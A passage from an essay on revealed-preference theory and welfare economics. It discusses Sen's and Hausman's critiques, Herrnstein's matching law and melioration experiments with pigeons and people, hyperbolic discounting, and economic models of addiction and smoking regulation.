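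In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen denied that choices have any such property. A guest offered a bowl of two apples takes one. If there had been only one, he would have left it, because he thinks it rude to take the last. So whether he prefers an apple to nothing depends on how many there are. This violates a standard condition, which Rubinstein and Salant state for choices from any set of options: removing options that a person didn't choose shouldn't change the choice. But the guest isn't confused, since his choices follow from liking apples and wanting to be polite.

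The obvious reply is that the guest's options differ in the two cases, since taking the last apple isn't the same as taking one of two. Beck discusses a similar example by the philosopher Johanna Thoma. A woman drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. If we distinguish tea before a meeting from tea on an ordinary day, her preferences don't conflict.

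This reply is correct about both people, but the first shopper could also say that beans at £2 are a different thing from beans at £1. If every change in circumstances creates a new option, nobody can choose the same option twice, and no behaviour violates any axiom. The economist therefore has to decide which differences count. For this guest, the number of apples left in the bowl should count and the colour of the bowl presumably should not, but the economist needs to know something about manners to judge that.

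Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky also found experimental evidence that the available options can affect welfare. They studied how people divided money in a laboratory and surveyed people about decisions with real consequences. Preferences depended on the set of options, so methods based on revealed preference mismeasured welfare. For example, someone may share her money when she has the chance but wish the chance had never come up. Letting people choose between menus didn't solve the problem, as Kőszegi and Rabin's example of the apple and the candy suggested it might not. Bernheim and colleagues propose combining choices with people's reports of their well-being, though they found that happiness and satisfaction don't capture everything that matters to welfare.

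### Romeo's mistake

At the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo finds Juliet in a tomb, drugged but alive. He thinks she is dead and drinks poison, when he could have waited an hour and left with her. If preference is just choice, then Romeo preferred death to a life with Juliet, which is clearly false.

This is Hausman's objection that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes, and it applies to far more than tragedies. In *Revealed-Preference Theory*, Hausman (2011) thinks economists already treat preferences as states of mind. He doesn't think they should change this practice, but he thinks some of them misdescribe it. In an earlier paper, *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) suggests that this happened because economists rightly wanted theories they could test, and mistook this for a requirement never to mention states of mind.

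The problem is easy to miss in consumer choice theory because, as Beck notes, its models usually assume that buyers know everything relevant about what they are buying. That assumption is reasonable enough for rice, but less so for a pension or a used car.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how an observer could also work out someone's beliefs from their choices between bets, if those choices satisfy certain axioms. If a woman prefers a bet that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow to one that pays £10 if it doesn't, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. But this assumes that she values £10 equally in either case. Suppose we offer Romeo a choice between 100 ducats if Juliet is alive and 100 ducats if she is dead. He might well bet that she is alive, even if he is nearly sure that she isn't, because money would be no use to him without her. Someone who knows only which bet he took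 will get his beliefs wrong, and then his preferences too.

### Preference as a summary of choice

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended revealed preference in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argued that saying a person maximises utility only describes how she chooses. In their view, a theory that mentions her brain or her feelings adds to economics only if it leads to new predictions about her choices, which economists can test by observing what she chooses.

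Defining preference by choice is useful partly because it doesn't require knowing people's motives. A government that wants to predict how much less sugar people will buy after a tax doesn't need to know whether they buy it out of habit, greed or love for their grandchildren. The forecast may still be accurate even if a psychological theory of motivation turns out to be false. The definition can also apply to households and firms, which make choices without having a single mind.

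However, critics think economists can have these advantages without identifying preference with choice. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences, like electrons, are real even though nobody observes them directly. Beck adds that an economist can treat a preference as whatever state plays a certain role in producing choices, and leave the details to psychologists. He also thinks beliefs matter even for prediction. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado, an economist who records a preference for doing that will probably mispredict what she does next.

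Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, finds that the current version of the theory partly escapes Sen's objections, because its defenders don't deny that people have motives. He thinks the objections still apply outside consumer choice and markets. For example, a person may have no settled ranking of two careers, which the theory has no good way to represent.

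Gul and Pesendorfer use the word "welfare", although people sometimes defend revealed preference by saying that it makes no claim about welfare. *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?* (Schipper, 2009) quotes them as writing that "welfare is defined to be synonymous with choice behavior". This only stipulates how to use a word, so it doesn't tell us whether people's lives go well. When an economist of this school says that a sugar tax reduces shoppers' welfare, she can only mean that they would choose to be without the tax, which doesn't tell a minister whether it would be bad for them.

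Schipper argues that the stipulation doesn't match how economists use the word. Suppose a closed box selects *x* when it could have selected *y*. On Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, whatever is inside has increased its welfare. Then someone opens the box and finds a machine. Most economists would feel tricked. Observing more choices would not have helped them, because for any finite set of options somebody could build a machine that chooses exactly as a given person does. Someone who thinks that some machines have welfare can accept this argument too, since they will presumably want to look at how a machine works before deciding whether it has welfare.

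### What would license a conclusion about welfare?

If preference is only a summary of choice, an economist needs a further premise to get from "she chose it" to "it was good for her". Hausman and McPherson supply one with their view that preferences are evidence of welfare. People's choices are good evidence when they are choosing for their own benefit, know the relevant facts, and are better judges of the matter than anyone who might choose for them.

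This explains why the examples in this section differ. The shopper probably knows better than any official whether she would enjoy rice or beans tonight. The woman who buys eggs for the sake of the hens isn't choosing for her own benefit, and Romeo doesn't know the relevant fact. A revealed-preference theorist has to treat all three choices the same way, unless she uses information about motives and beliefs.

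The premise that preferences are good evidence of welfare is empirical, and nobody can establish it from choices alone. Testing it requires some idea of what welfare is, but not a complete theory. Doctors knew that a broken leg was bad for their patients long before anyone had a satisfactory theory of welfare, and most people would agree that Romeo's choice turned out badly for him. Rawls's grass counter, who meets all the conditions, is a harder case because her critics have no agreed measure of welfare to set against her choices.

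If we treat preferences as evidence, we can also overrule them. Sunstein (2020) proposes in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that regulators should presume in favour of people's informed and unbiased choices about their own lives, but may set that presumption aside if the choices make those lives go worse.

Inconsistent choices can still be evidence of a person's preferences. Green and Hojman (2007), in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, treat a chooser as someone with several conflicting preferences who compromises between them. They work out which sets of preferences could explain her choices, then calculate limits on how much a change could help or harm her. For the shopper whose choices of rice and beans were inconsistent, this is more useful than the conclusion that she has no utility function. But Green and Hojman still assume that satisfying her preferences is good for her.

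### Which divisions of goods could be efficient?

Economists often judge economic policy by whether the result is Pareto efficient. A division of goods is Pareto efficient if no other division of the same goods would give someone a bundle they prefer without giving anyone else a bundle they like less. Checking this usually requires knowing everyone's utility function. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Empirical welfare economics*, ask what an economist can conclude from only a record of what people bought.

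Chambers and Echenique assume that people prefer more to less and like mixtures, so that if two bundles are both at least as good as a third, a blend of the two is as well. One bundle *bests* a second if it is a blend of bundles that are each revealed preferred to the second bundle, directly or through a chain of purchases. They prove that a division of goods could be efficient, for some preferences that fit everyone's purchases, exactly when no redivision would give everyone a bundle that bests their present one, strictly for at least one person.

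One of their examples includes the consistent shopper. As before, she buys (1, 2) when rice costs £2 and beans £1, and (2, 1) when the prices are reversed. On other occasions, she spent her £4 on four kilos of beans at the first prices and on four kilos of rice at the second. Nobody has recorded her neighbour's purchases.

Suppose the shopper has four kilos of beans and the neighbour has one kilo of rice. If they swapped the rice for a kilo of beans, the shopper would have (1, 3), and we can work out that she would prefer this:

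1. She once bought (1, 2) when four kilos of beans cost the same, so she likes it at least as much.
2. A bundle of (1.5, 2.5) has more of both foods than (1, 2), so she likes it better than four kilos of beans.
3. If we blend two parts of that bundle with one part of the four kilos of beans, we get (1, 3), so she likes (1, 3) better than four kilos of beans.

The present division is therefore efficient only if the neighbour strictly prefers a kilo of rice to a kilo of beans. If instead the shopper has four kilos of rice and the neighbour has one kilo of beans, the same reasoning shows that this division is efficient only if the neighbour strictly prefers the beans. Either division could be efficient, but not both, and an economist who tested one proposal at a time would pass both.

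The test is most informative when a proposal fails it, because the proposal is then inefficient under all preferences of the assumed kind that fit the purchases. If a proposal passes, we know only that it is efficient under some of those preferences. Chambers and Echenique call this perhaps the main limitation of their approach. The same limitation kept us from determining how the shopper ranks (1, 2) and (2, 1).

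The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that mixtures are good. Somebody who would like two cats, or two parrots, may not want one of each. Afriat's theorem implies that purchases at fixed prices can never refute this assumption, because if they fit any utility function that rises with the quantity of goods, they also fit one on which mixtures are good. So we can't learn from the shopper's receipts whether step 3 is true of her.

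"Efficient" here means efficient at satisfying preferences. If the neighbour's rice contains arsenic and neither of them knows it, a swap they both want would poison the shopper.

Sometimes people's choices don't reveal that one outcome would be better for everyone than another. Rubinstein and Salant describe a game that we can imagine as two friends who meet for lunch every week but can't phone each other. Both would most like to meet at the Italian café, next best at the Greek one, and neither wants to eat alone. They are in the habit of going to the Greek café. Each reveals a preference for eating there together over eating alone at the Italian one, but neither can choose where the other goes, so their choices don't reveal that both would rather eat together at the Italian café. To learn this, an observer would have to ask them or let one of them choose for both.

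## Pigeons and people who miss the larger payoff

In the 1970s the psychologist Howard Rachlin and several colleagues, some of them economists, began to analyse laboratory animals' choices the way economists analyse shoppers' choices. A pigeon has limited time in the experimental chamber, much as a shopper has limited money, and the schedule of reinforcement determines how many pecks it must make for food. According to their maximisation theory, which they set out at length in 1981, the pigeon chooses between whole mixes of activities that the schedule allows, and picks the one it values most. For example, it might choose between pecking for most of an hour to get 30 helpings of grain and pecking for 20 minutes to get 12 helpings, which would leave time to preen.

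Pigeons can't say what they value, so psychologists infer it from their choices. The theory would be untestable if psychologists could infer new values for every reinforcement schedule. They have to find values that stay the same when the schedule changes, just as a shopper's ranking of goods should stay the same when prices change.

The Harvard psychologist Richard Herrnstein argued in *Rational Choice Theory* (1990) that maximisation describes how people should choose but not how they actually choose. He had been collecting evidence for a rival theory since 1961.

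### The matching law

In Herrnstein's 1961 experiment, a hungry pigeon could peck at two keys. Each key had a timer that made food available after varying intervals, and the next peck on that key delivered it. Psychologists call this a variable-interval schedule. Once the pigeon's behaviour had settled down, it fitted this equation, the matching law:

*b*₁ / (*b*₁ + *b*₂) = *r*₁ / (*r*₁ + *r*₂)

Here *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the rates of pecking on the two keys, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rates at which the pigeon gets food from them. If the left key supplies 40 helpings an hour and the right key 20, the pigeon makes two-thirds of its pecks on the left. The law implies that *r*₁/*b*₁ = *r*₂/*b*₂, so pecks on either key yield the same amount of food on average. Prelec (1982), in *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function*, reports that the law holds for a wide variety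 of species and situations.

The matching law is easy to confuse with probability matching, as *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* (2008) points out. Suppose one lever pays off 60% of the time and another 30%, regardless of what anyone chooses. Someone who matched probabilities would choose the better lever two-thirds of the time and earn less than by always choosing it. Someone who always chose it would still satisfy the matching law, because all their choices and all their rewards would come from that lever. In simple cases like this, the matching law and maximising agree.

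They can disagree when choosing an option changes how rewarding it is. Herrnstein imagines a tennis player whose opponent has come to the net. She can lob the ball over him or try to pass him. A lob wins 90% of the time if he doesn't expect it and 10% if he fully expects it, while a passing shot wins 40% of the time if he doesn't expect it and 30% if he does. Most people Herrnstein asked said they would use whichever shot was working better and switch when the other overtook it. If the chances change steadily with the opponent's expectations, a player who does this will end up lobbing two-thirds of the time, and both shots will win about 37% of the points. If she lobbed only 40% of the time, she would win about 44%. But her lobs would then win 58% of the time and her passing shots only 34%, so she would need some discipline to keep hitting passing shots.

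Herrnstein used the term *melioration* for the drift towards whichever option currently yields more reward per choice. The drift stops when the options yield equal reward per choice, the state the matching law describes, or when only one option is still chosen.

### When the better option is always worse

Suppose a machine has two buttons, A and B, and let *x* be the share of your last ten choices that went to A. Button A pays 10 − 6*x* and button B pays 8 − 6*x*, so A always pays 2 more than B. Your average payoff is

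*x*(10 − 6*x*) + (1 − *x*)(8 − 6*x*) = 8 − 4*x*,

which falls as you choose A more often.

| Share of choices given to A | A pays | B pays | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Half | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| All | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Someone who meliorates will always choose A and earn 4 each time, while someone who always chooses B will earn 8. Comparing the buttons never shows the meliorator her mistake, because whenever she tries B it gives her 2 less than A.

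Each choice of A brings in an extra 2 at once. It also raises *x* by a tenth for ten choices, which reduces the payoff by 0.6 each time, or 6 altogether. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, call such a loss an *internality*, by analogy with the externalities that a factory imposes on its neighbours. They write μ for the weight a person gives to these indirect effects, with μ = 0 for pure melioration and μ = 1 for maximisation. In this example, a person chooses A whenever 2 is greater than 6μ, so she can take the internality into account and still end up with the worst result if she gives it less than a third of its proper weight.

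### The money machine

In a 1986 laboratory experiment, none of the 17 volunteers found the strategy that would have earned them the most money. They had ten minutes to press either of two keys, earning two cents per press, and had to wait after each press. The wait was always two seconds shorter after one key than after the other, but each press of the quicker key lengthened the waits after the next few presses, whichever key they pressed. The best strategy was to avoid the quicker key altogether, yet 16 of the 17 volunteers used it more than half the time, and over 40% used it at least nine times out of ten.

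In their 1993 study, Herrnstein and colleagues looked for the conditions under which people do better. Volunteers at Harvard and the University of Chicago operated a "money machine" on a computer screen, earning about $10 in a session of an hour or less. In one experiment, 24 people earned one-cent coins that fell from two hoppers. The quicker hopper's coins took 2 + 4*x* seconds to fall and the slower hopper's took 4 + 4*x*, where *x* is now the share of the last ten choices that went to the quicker hopper. Someone who always used the slower hopper would get a coin every four seconds, but someone who always used the quicker one would get one every six. On average, people chose the quicker hopper nearly 80% of the time.

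Another 20 people faced a choice with the same structure, but with coins that differed in value instead of speed. The more valuable coin was always worth 0.3 cents more, but choosing it reduced the value of both. These people chose the more valuable coin only about 30% of the time. They could read each coin's value on the screen, whereas the others had to judge the delays, and this probably made the internality easier to notice. People also tended to do better when the internality depended on fewer past choices. But in a later experiment with delays, people still used the quicker hopper nearly half the time even when only the last three choices mattered, about fifteen seconds' worth.

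The researchers then tried telling people about the internality. They divided 36 people into three groups of twelve and gave them the version with delays:

| Hint | Share of choices given to the quicker option | People close to the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0 of 12 |
| Repeated choices may affect the speed of one or both options | 0.73 | 1 of 12 |
| Which option speeds up both and which slows down both | 0.40 | 3 of 12 |

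These shares are from the last third of the session. The strong hint nearly told people what to do, but most of them still didn't do it. People given the vaguer hint got worse with practice, as their share rose from 0.58 in the first two-thirds of the session to 0.73 in the last third.

When the researchers asked people afterwards how they had chosen, many of those who had meliorated most said they had tried to pick the shorter delay each time. Several people who had received a hint could state a reasonable rule for earning more, but had still chosen badly on more than a quarter of the trials. Others said they hadn't believed the instructions, or had stopped believing them because of their results.

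It seems more likely that the people who always picked the shorter delay were trying to earn money and got it wrong than that they wanted something else. An economist couldn't explain their choices as giving up a few coins to wait less, because they had the longest waits as well as the fewest coins. The economist would need the more complicated explanation that they liked having a wait shorter than the alternative at that moment, even though it was longer than the waits they could have had all along.

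Herrnstein and colleagues couldn't agree about what went wrong. People may not have understood how the machine worked, a mistake like that of the hiker who drinks from the dirty stream, or they may have understood but been unable to resist the quicker coin, which is more like a craving. To test this, the researchers ran sessions in which each coin that fell was a loss, so that an impatient preference for the quicker coin would save people money. People did slightly better in these sessions, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Impatience may therefore have played a small part, but the effect of the hints suggests that ignorance played a larger one.

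### Pigeons that give up food

Pigeons make the same mistake with food. In an experiment that Herrnstein describes, pigeons could work on either of two schedules. The first schedule's timer ran only while the pigeon was working on it. The second's ran all the time, and any food it released stayed there until the pigeon collected it. The pigeons could get the most food by spending most of their time on the first schedule and checking the second occasionally. At the start of one stage, two pigeons were doing roughly this. Over several weeks they spent more and more time on the second schedule, and ended up losing more than a third of their food. In the experiment as a whole, the pigeons would have got more food by dividing their time at random. Herrnstein adds that pied wagtails around Oxford also spend too much time at a food source that they need to visit only occasionally.

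But pigeons don't always meliorate either, at least if we measure what they get in food. In *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons*, Smith, Bailey and colleagues (2016) gave pigeons two options. One led half the time to a signal that was always followed by food, and otherwise to a blackout and no food. The other always led to a signal that was followed by food half the time. Both options gave food on half the trials, but the pigeons strongly preferred the one with the reliable signal. The researchers then reduced how often the reliable signal appeared, to 25% and later 12.5% of trials. The pigeons still preferred that option, even at 12.5%, when it gave them a quarter as much food as the other.

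A meliorating pigeon should have moved to the option that gave more food per choice. Herrnstein's followers could reply that the reliable signal is itself reinforcing, and the researchers do explain the preference by the signal's value. But Herrnstein had complained that economists can always save their theory by assuming that people get utility from whatever they chose, and he admitted that reinforcement theorists can do the same. So the reply needs independent evidence of the signal's value.

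### Belke's pigeons

In 1992 Terry Belke published an experiment in which pigeons chose between two options, neither of which had a larger payoff. He first trained them on two pairs of variable-interval schedules, with a different signal for each schedule. In one pair, food became available every 20 seconds on average on one key and every 40 seconds on the other. In the other pair, the averages were 40 and 80 seconds. He then presented the two 40-second signals together for the first time. A pigeon that valued the signals by how often they had led to food should have had no preference. According to *The active time model of concurrent choice* (2024), Belke's pigeons preferred the signal from the 40–80 pair by about four to one. Several other laboratories have run similar experiments and always found a preference in the same direction, but only two of the four theories this paper compares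 predict it.

The preferred signal had been the better one in its pair, while the other had been the worse one in its pair. Zentall, Weaver and Sherburne (1996), in *Value transfer in concurrent-schedule discriminations by pigeons*, suggest that this preference may be an effect of contrast, in which an option seems better because it appeared beside a poor one. But in a different kind of experiment, Zentall and Sherburne had found the opposite. When pigeons chose between two signals that had never brought food, they preferred the one that had appeared beside a signal that always brought food. So whether appearing beside a better signal makes a signal more or less appealing depends on details of the training.

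This is awkward for anyone who measures value by choice. Suppose a woman used to live in a town with two equally good cafés. One was the best on its street, and the other was only the second best on a smarter street. If she always goes to the first when she visits, that doesn't show that its coffee is better or that she would enjoy her morning less at the other. Her preference is a poor measure of each café's value to her, though it isn't a serious mistake.

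### A hundred dollars tomorrow

Some people miss a larger payoff because they would have to wait for it. Herrnstein asked people to imagine winning a lottery and choosing between $100 tomorrow and $115 a week later. A fair proportion chose the $100. He then offered them $100 tomorrow or $140,000 a year later, and everybody chose to wait. Finally, he offered $100 in 52 weeks or $115 in 53 weeks, and most of those who had taken the $100 in the first lottery preferred the $115.

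Herrnstein put these riddles to people informally. He says in a footnote that nobody had run a formal experiment with them, and he gives no counts. The payments were hypothetical, but he told people to imagine that a Federal Reserve bank would hold the prize and a bonded courier would deliver it, so that they wouldn't choose the earlier payment out of doubt about the later one.

The usual economic theory assumes that people discount the future exponentially, which means by a fixed percentage for each week of delay. If someone gives up $115 to get $100 a week sooner, her discount rate is at least 15% a week. At that rate, $140,000 a year later is worth $97.69, so she should turn it down for $100 tomorrow. She should also prefer $100 in 52 weeks to $115 in 53, because delaying both payments equally doesn't change which is worth more.

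Herrnstein thinks that people discount hyperbolically instead, so that the discount rate itself falls as the delay gets longer. In the simplest version, a payment of *M* after a delay of *t* weeks has a present value of

*V* = *M* / (1 + *kt*),

where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 0.2, this formula fits all three answers, ignoring the odd day:

- $115 in a week is worth about $96, so $100 now is better.
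- $140,000 in a year is worth about $12,300, which is far more than $100 now.
- $100 in 52 weeks is worth $8.77, and $115 in 53 weeks is worth $9.91.

The formula also predicts a *preference reversal*. If the woman could keep changing her mind about the last lottery, she would want the $115 until about twelve days before the $100 was due, then switch to the $100. Something similar may explain why she can decide at dinner to watch one episode and go to bed at eleven, then at eleven prefer another episode to an extra hour of sleep.

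Herrnstein's questions are only indirect evidence of this reversal. They show that people don't apply one fixed discount rate to delays of different lengths, but he asked them all on the same day, and he would have had to come back 52 weeks later to find out whether people changed their minds. His better evidence for reversals is everyday behaviour, such as people paying to stay at a dieting resort so that they can't overeat. He also cites experiments on several species, including humans, that favour hyperbolic discounting. But most of these depend on the assumption that the subjects obey the matching law, so someone who doubts the law has some reason to doubt the experiments too.

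### Is value always maximised?

Drazen Prelec, who studied with Herrnstein, argued in the early 1980s that the trouble with maximisation theory doesn't depend on assumptions about what animals value. A maximiser should respond to how much *more* food it would get by pecking a little faster, whereas a matcher responds to how much food its pecks bring on average. These amounts can be very different. In *The Empirical Claims of Maximization Theory*, Prelec (1983) discusses a pigeon that pecked 72 times a minute on a key where food became available about every five minutes. The pigeon was already getting nearly all the food almost as soon as it appeared, so pecking faster would have brought less than one extra helping for every 150,000 extra pecks.

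If the pigeon is a maximiser, its last few pecks each minute must be worth the effort even at those odds. It should then peck at least as fast on a key that delivers food for one peck in 150,000, where getting one helping would take, on average, more than a day of non-stop pecking. Hardly anyone thinks it would. The matching law predicts that the pigeon would keep up its rate if about one peck in 400 produced food, which agrees much better with the evidence. Rachlin replied that gambling one extra peck on such long odds is different from pecking at them continuously. But as Prelec points out, the theory is about long-run rates of pecking and feeding, so it doesn't distinguish between the two.

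William Vaughan had found a cleaner test, a schedule that adds food to a store at a steady rate and lets each peck take out one helping if there is any. Once a pigeon is pecking faster than the store fills, extra pecks bring no more food, so a maximiser should slow down. Vaughan's pigeons pecked about as fast as they would have on an ordinary variable-interval schedule. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* (Gallistel, 2025) reviews more recent evidence that animals compute and remember rates of reinforcement. In one experiment, how often they checked for food was proportional to these rates over a very wide range. This evidence fits Prelec's view that average rates control behaviour, though it doesn't show that animals never notice what an extra response would bring.

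Maximisation theorists can answer by changing their assumptions about value. But suppose two keys deliver the same grain for the same kind of peck. One rewards an average of one peck in 100, and the other is on a variable-interval schedule. If the pigeon cares only about its total grain and total pecks, we can work out the theory's prediction without knowing anything else about its tastes. The ratio of pecks on the two keys should be about ten times the ratio of food from them, but in experiments of this kind it is about twice the ratio of food.

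Kagel, Battalio and Green tried to explain such results by supposing that pecking gets more tiring as the pigeon does more of it. According to Prelec, their formula works only because it counts the tiredness from each key separately, as if 100 pecks on one key were more tiring than 50 on each of two. This amounts to assuming that the pigeon likes to divide its pecks evenly. It may, but the only evidence for this preference is the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

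In later work, *Behavioral economics without anomalies*, Rachlin (1995) proposes to start from the axiom that value is always maximised. He complains that researchers who treat irrational choices as exceptions to a rational system have found so many that little of the system is left. He explains the apparent exceptions as either nonexponential discounting or conflicts between a single act and a longer pattern of acts. For example, the person who takes $100 tomorrow and later prefers $115 picks whatever has the higher present value each time. The woman with the series may value one more episode above an hour's sleep, while valuing a month of early nights above a month of late ones.

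The axiom alone is compatible with any choices, since an observer can assign whatever values fit them. Requiring the values to be consistent may not help much. According to an editors' note to Allen (2006), the biologist Alex Kacelnik worries that a ban on circular preferences rules out very little behaviour if preferences can depend on an animal's state or the context. Even without that allowance, every choice Belke's pigeons made fits a single ranking, with the 20-second signal first, the 40-second signal from the poorer pair second, the other 40-second signal third and the 80-second signal last.

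The axiom becomes testable when somebody says in advance what the animal values and which differences between options it cares about. "Pigeons maximise grain and treat pecks on either key alike" was a good scientific claim, and experiments refuted it. A general claim about hyperbolic discounting is also testable if *k* has to stay the same from one choice to the next. Rachlin's axiom could still be a useful instruction to keep looking for a value function that works, much as Meehl thought a reinforcer should work in more than one situation. But the axiom is not evidence that people choose well, because if every choice maximises value, no choice can count as bad. Economists have used similar reasoning to describe even addiction as rational.

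The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* proves that matching results from partial maximisation, in which a chooser looks for the best return but leaves out some of the effects of past choices. So we can say that the people at the money machine failed to maximise, or that they maximised with a poor idea of how the machine works. Either description allows for a mistake, as long as we still take coins to be what they wanted. Researchers still disagree about why matching is so common when it generally earns the chooser less, as *Matching provides efficient decisions* (2024) acknowledges.

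### Which choices show what a person values?

Prelec describes a diner who has lunch at the same restaurant every day. The menu has one plain dish, which is always moderately good, and one exotic dish, which is delicious after a long break but dull when eaten two days in a row. She could pick whichever dish appeals more each day, choose so that the two dishes are equally enjoyable on average, or plan for the most enjoyment over the year. To show how far these rules differ, Prelec calculates what a player would earn by following each one in a game with money prizes. One option wins 3% of the time. The other has a 2% chance on each round of setting up a prize, which stays until the player collects it.

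| Rule | Way of playing | Prizes per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise in the long run | Twelve rounds of the steady option, then one of the other | 4.55 |
| Maximise on each round | Alternate | 3.48 |
| Match | Equalise the average chance of winning on the two options | 3.00 |

Prelec says that nobody could dismiss any of these rules as irrational. That seems too generous for the game, since a player who wants prizes and understands the game has no reason to settle for 3 when she could have 4.55. The lunches are less clear. The diner may want the most enjoyment over the year, or she may hate eating the plain dish twelve times in a row for the sake of a treat and prefer a nicer lunch today. If she picks the more appealing dish every day, we can't tell whether she has rejected the long-run plan or never thought of it.

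Many people would say that we should trust what a person wants well before the moment of choice. At dinner, the woman can compare an early night with another episode while no episode is about to start, and most of us advise our friends as we would advise ourselves about a choice a year away. Herrnstein quotes David Hume, who observed that when he considered an action he would perform in a year, he always resolved to prefer the greater good. Herrnstein and colleagues add that customs such as fixed mealtimes and the nine-to-five working day may exist partly to protect people from the choices they would make in the moment.

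But distance can mislead people too. A man who signs up in October for daily 6 a.m. swimming lessons starting in January may be ignoring how cold and tired he will be. When he stays in bed in January, he might be giving in to temptation, or he might have learned that the plan was bad. The discount formula describes his change of mind equally well in both cases. We could learn more by asking him in the afternoon whether he was glad he slept in, or by comparing his health and mood in the weeks when he swam and the weeks when he didn't. Both methods are reasonable, but they use evidence about how his life is going as well as the record of his choices.

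## The smoker who wants to stop: correcting desires for mistakes

A woman buys a pack of cigarettes every morning but has told her doctor that she wants to quit. If preference is just choice, she prefers smoking, whatever she told the doctor. Most people would say that she has conflicting desires and that the desire to smoke is the mistaken one. Philosophers and economists have tried to justify judgments like this by asking what a person would want if she made no mistakes.

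### Addiction as a consistent plan

In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that an addict may be carrying out a consistent plan. In their theory of rational addiction, a person decides how much to smoke by considering all the ways smoking will affect her future, including that smoking now makes smoking later more attractive. Economists call this effect adjacent complementarity (Levy, Norton and Smith 2016, *Tobacco Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*).

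Suppose a student is deciding whether to take up smoking, and we score each of her next two years by how well it goes for her. Smoking would add 3 to the first year. If she doesn't start, the second year will be worth 10. If she does, it will be worth 6 with cigarettes and 3 without them, because of withdrawal. She can foresee that she would carry on, so starting would make the second year worse by 4. If she gives next year less than three-quarters of the weight of this one, she will start. A year later she will continue, because 6 is more than 3. By then she may wish that she had never started, but she hasn't made a mistake by her own standards, because she foresaw the worse second year and accepted it in exchange for a better first one.

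The theory explains why addicts go on binges and why many quit abruptly instead of cutting down. It also implies that a tax that reduces smoking makes rational, informed smokers worse off, since they were already doing what was best for them.

It has more trouble with the woman who wants to quit, because it implies that she would quit if quitting were better by her own standards and wouldn't want to if it were worse. Levy and colleagues describe several later models that allow for her case. Orphanides and Zervos (1995) supposed that people don't know how easily they become addicted, so some smoke because they think the risk is low and find out too late that they were wrong. Suranovic, Goldfarb and Leonard (1999) supposed that people plan only for the present and that quitting is unpleasant. A smoker may then wish she were a non-smoker but find, every day, that quitting would be worse than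 smoking for one more day.

Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi (2001) assumed instead that smokers give extra weight to the present. Suppose quitting would make the woman worse off by 3 this year and better off by 5 next year, and she halves the value of everything in the future. Quitting now is worth −3 + 5/2, or −½, so she doesn't. Quitting next year is worth (−3 + 5)/2, or 1, so she sincerely plans to quit then. When next year comes, she will face the same choice and put it off again. This is a preference reversal like those Herrnstein described.

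### Do smokers want someone to stop them?

According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 68% of American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit and 53% had tried to in the past year, but only about 9% had recently succeeded. These figures suggest that most smokers aren't content, but they don't refute Becker and Murphy. Telling an interviewer that you want to quit takes no effort. An attempt is better evidence, but someone who doesn't know how bad withdrawal will be could sensibly try to quit and then go back to smoking.

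It is harder to explain why a consistent planner would pay to restrict her own choices, since she gains nothing by punishing herself for changing her mind. In a trial in the Philippines that Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman published in 2010, a bank offered smokers an account that paid no interest. They could deposit money for six months and then take a urine test. If they failed, the bank gave the money to charity. About 11% accepted. Smokers who received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a comparison group, and surprise tests a year after the offer suggested that the effect had lasted. So some smokers want a way to force themselves to stop. But most turned the account down, perhaps because they had no spare cash, expected to fail, or didn't want to quit.

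Payments to drug users also seem to have more effect than their size would suggest. Regier and Redish (2015), in *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes*, discuss programmes that reward people for clean urine samples. In one of them, the first clean sample earned points worth $2.50. They calculated that such a small incentive should reduce consumption by about 1.6%, based on a survey that asked cocaine users how much they would buy at different prices. They made similar predictions for 27 studies, and the actual effect was larger in 21 of them. The comparison is rough, because it applies one group's answers about cocaine to users of several drugs, and people who enter treatment presumably have other reasons to stop. Still, it suggests that we can't learn everything a drug user wants from her purchases. Regier and Redish also cite an experiment in which rats worked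 harder for a drug than for saccharin, but took the saccharin when they had to choose between the two. The two procedures rank the rewards differently, so anyone who defines value by behaviour has to decide which one measures it.

Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan (2005) compared cigarette taxes in the United States and Canada with surveys that asked people how happy they were. Because a tax can change who smokes, they studied people whose backgrounds made them likely to smoke. Higher taxes made these people happier relative to others, the opposite of what we would expect if smokers were already doing what was best for them.

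This is good but not conclusive evidence against Becker and Murphy. People who are likely to smoke often live with other smokers, so they may be happier partly because their families smoke less. Reports of happiness are also imperfect. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that people's judgements of how satisfied they are with their lives depend on what they happen to be thinking about. Levy and colleagues conclude that no empirical test clearly separates the rational models of smoking from those that allow for mistakes.

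### The price of lost pleasure

US agencies have to estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations, so they need a view on whether smokers are making a mistake. In 2010 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed graphic warnings on cigarette packs. The FDA (2010) valued the years of life that the warnings would save at $3.61 billion to $53.78 billion, depending on its assumptions. It then halved these amounts because people who gave up smoking would lose "consumer surplus", which is what a purchase is worth to the buyer beyond its price. It also halved its estimates of the benefits from less emphysema and lower medical spending.

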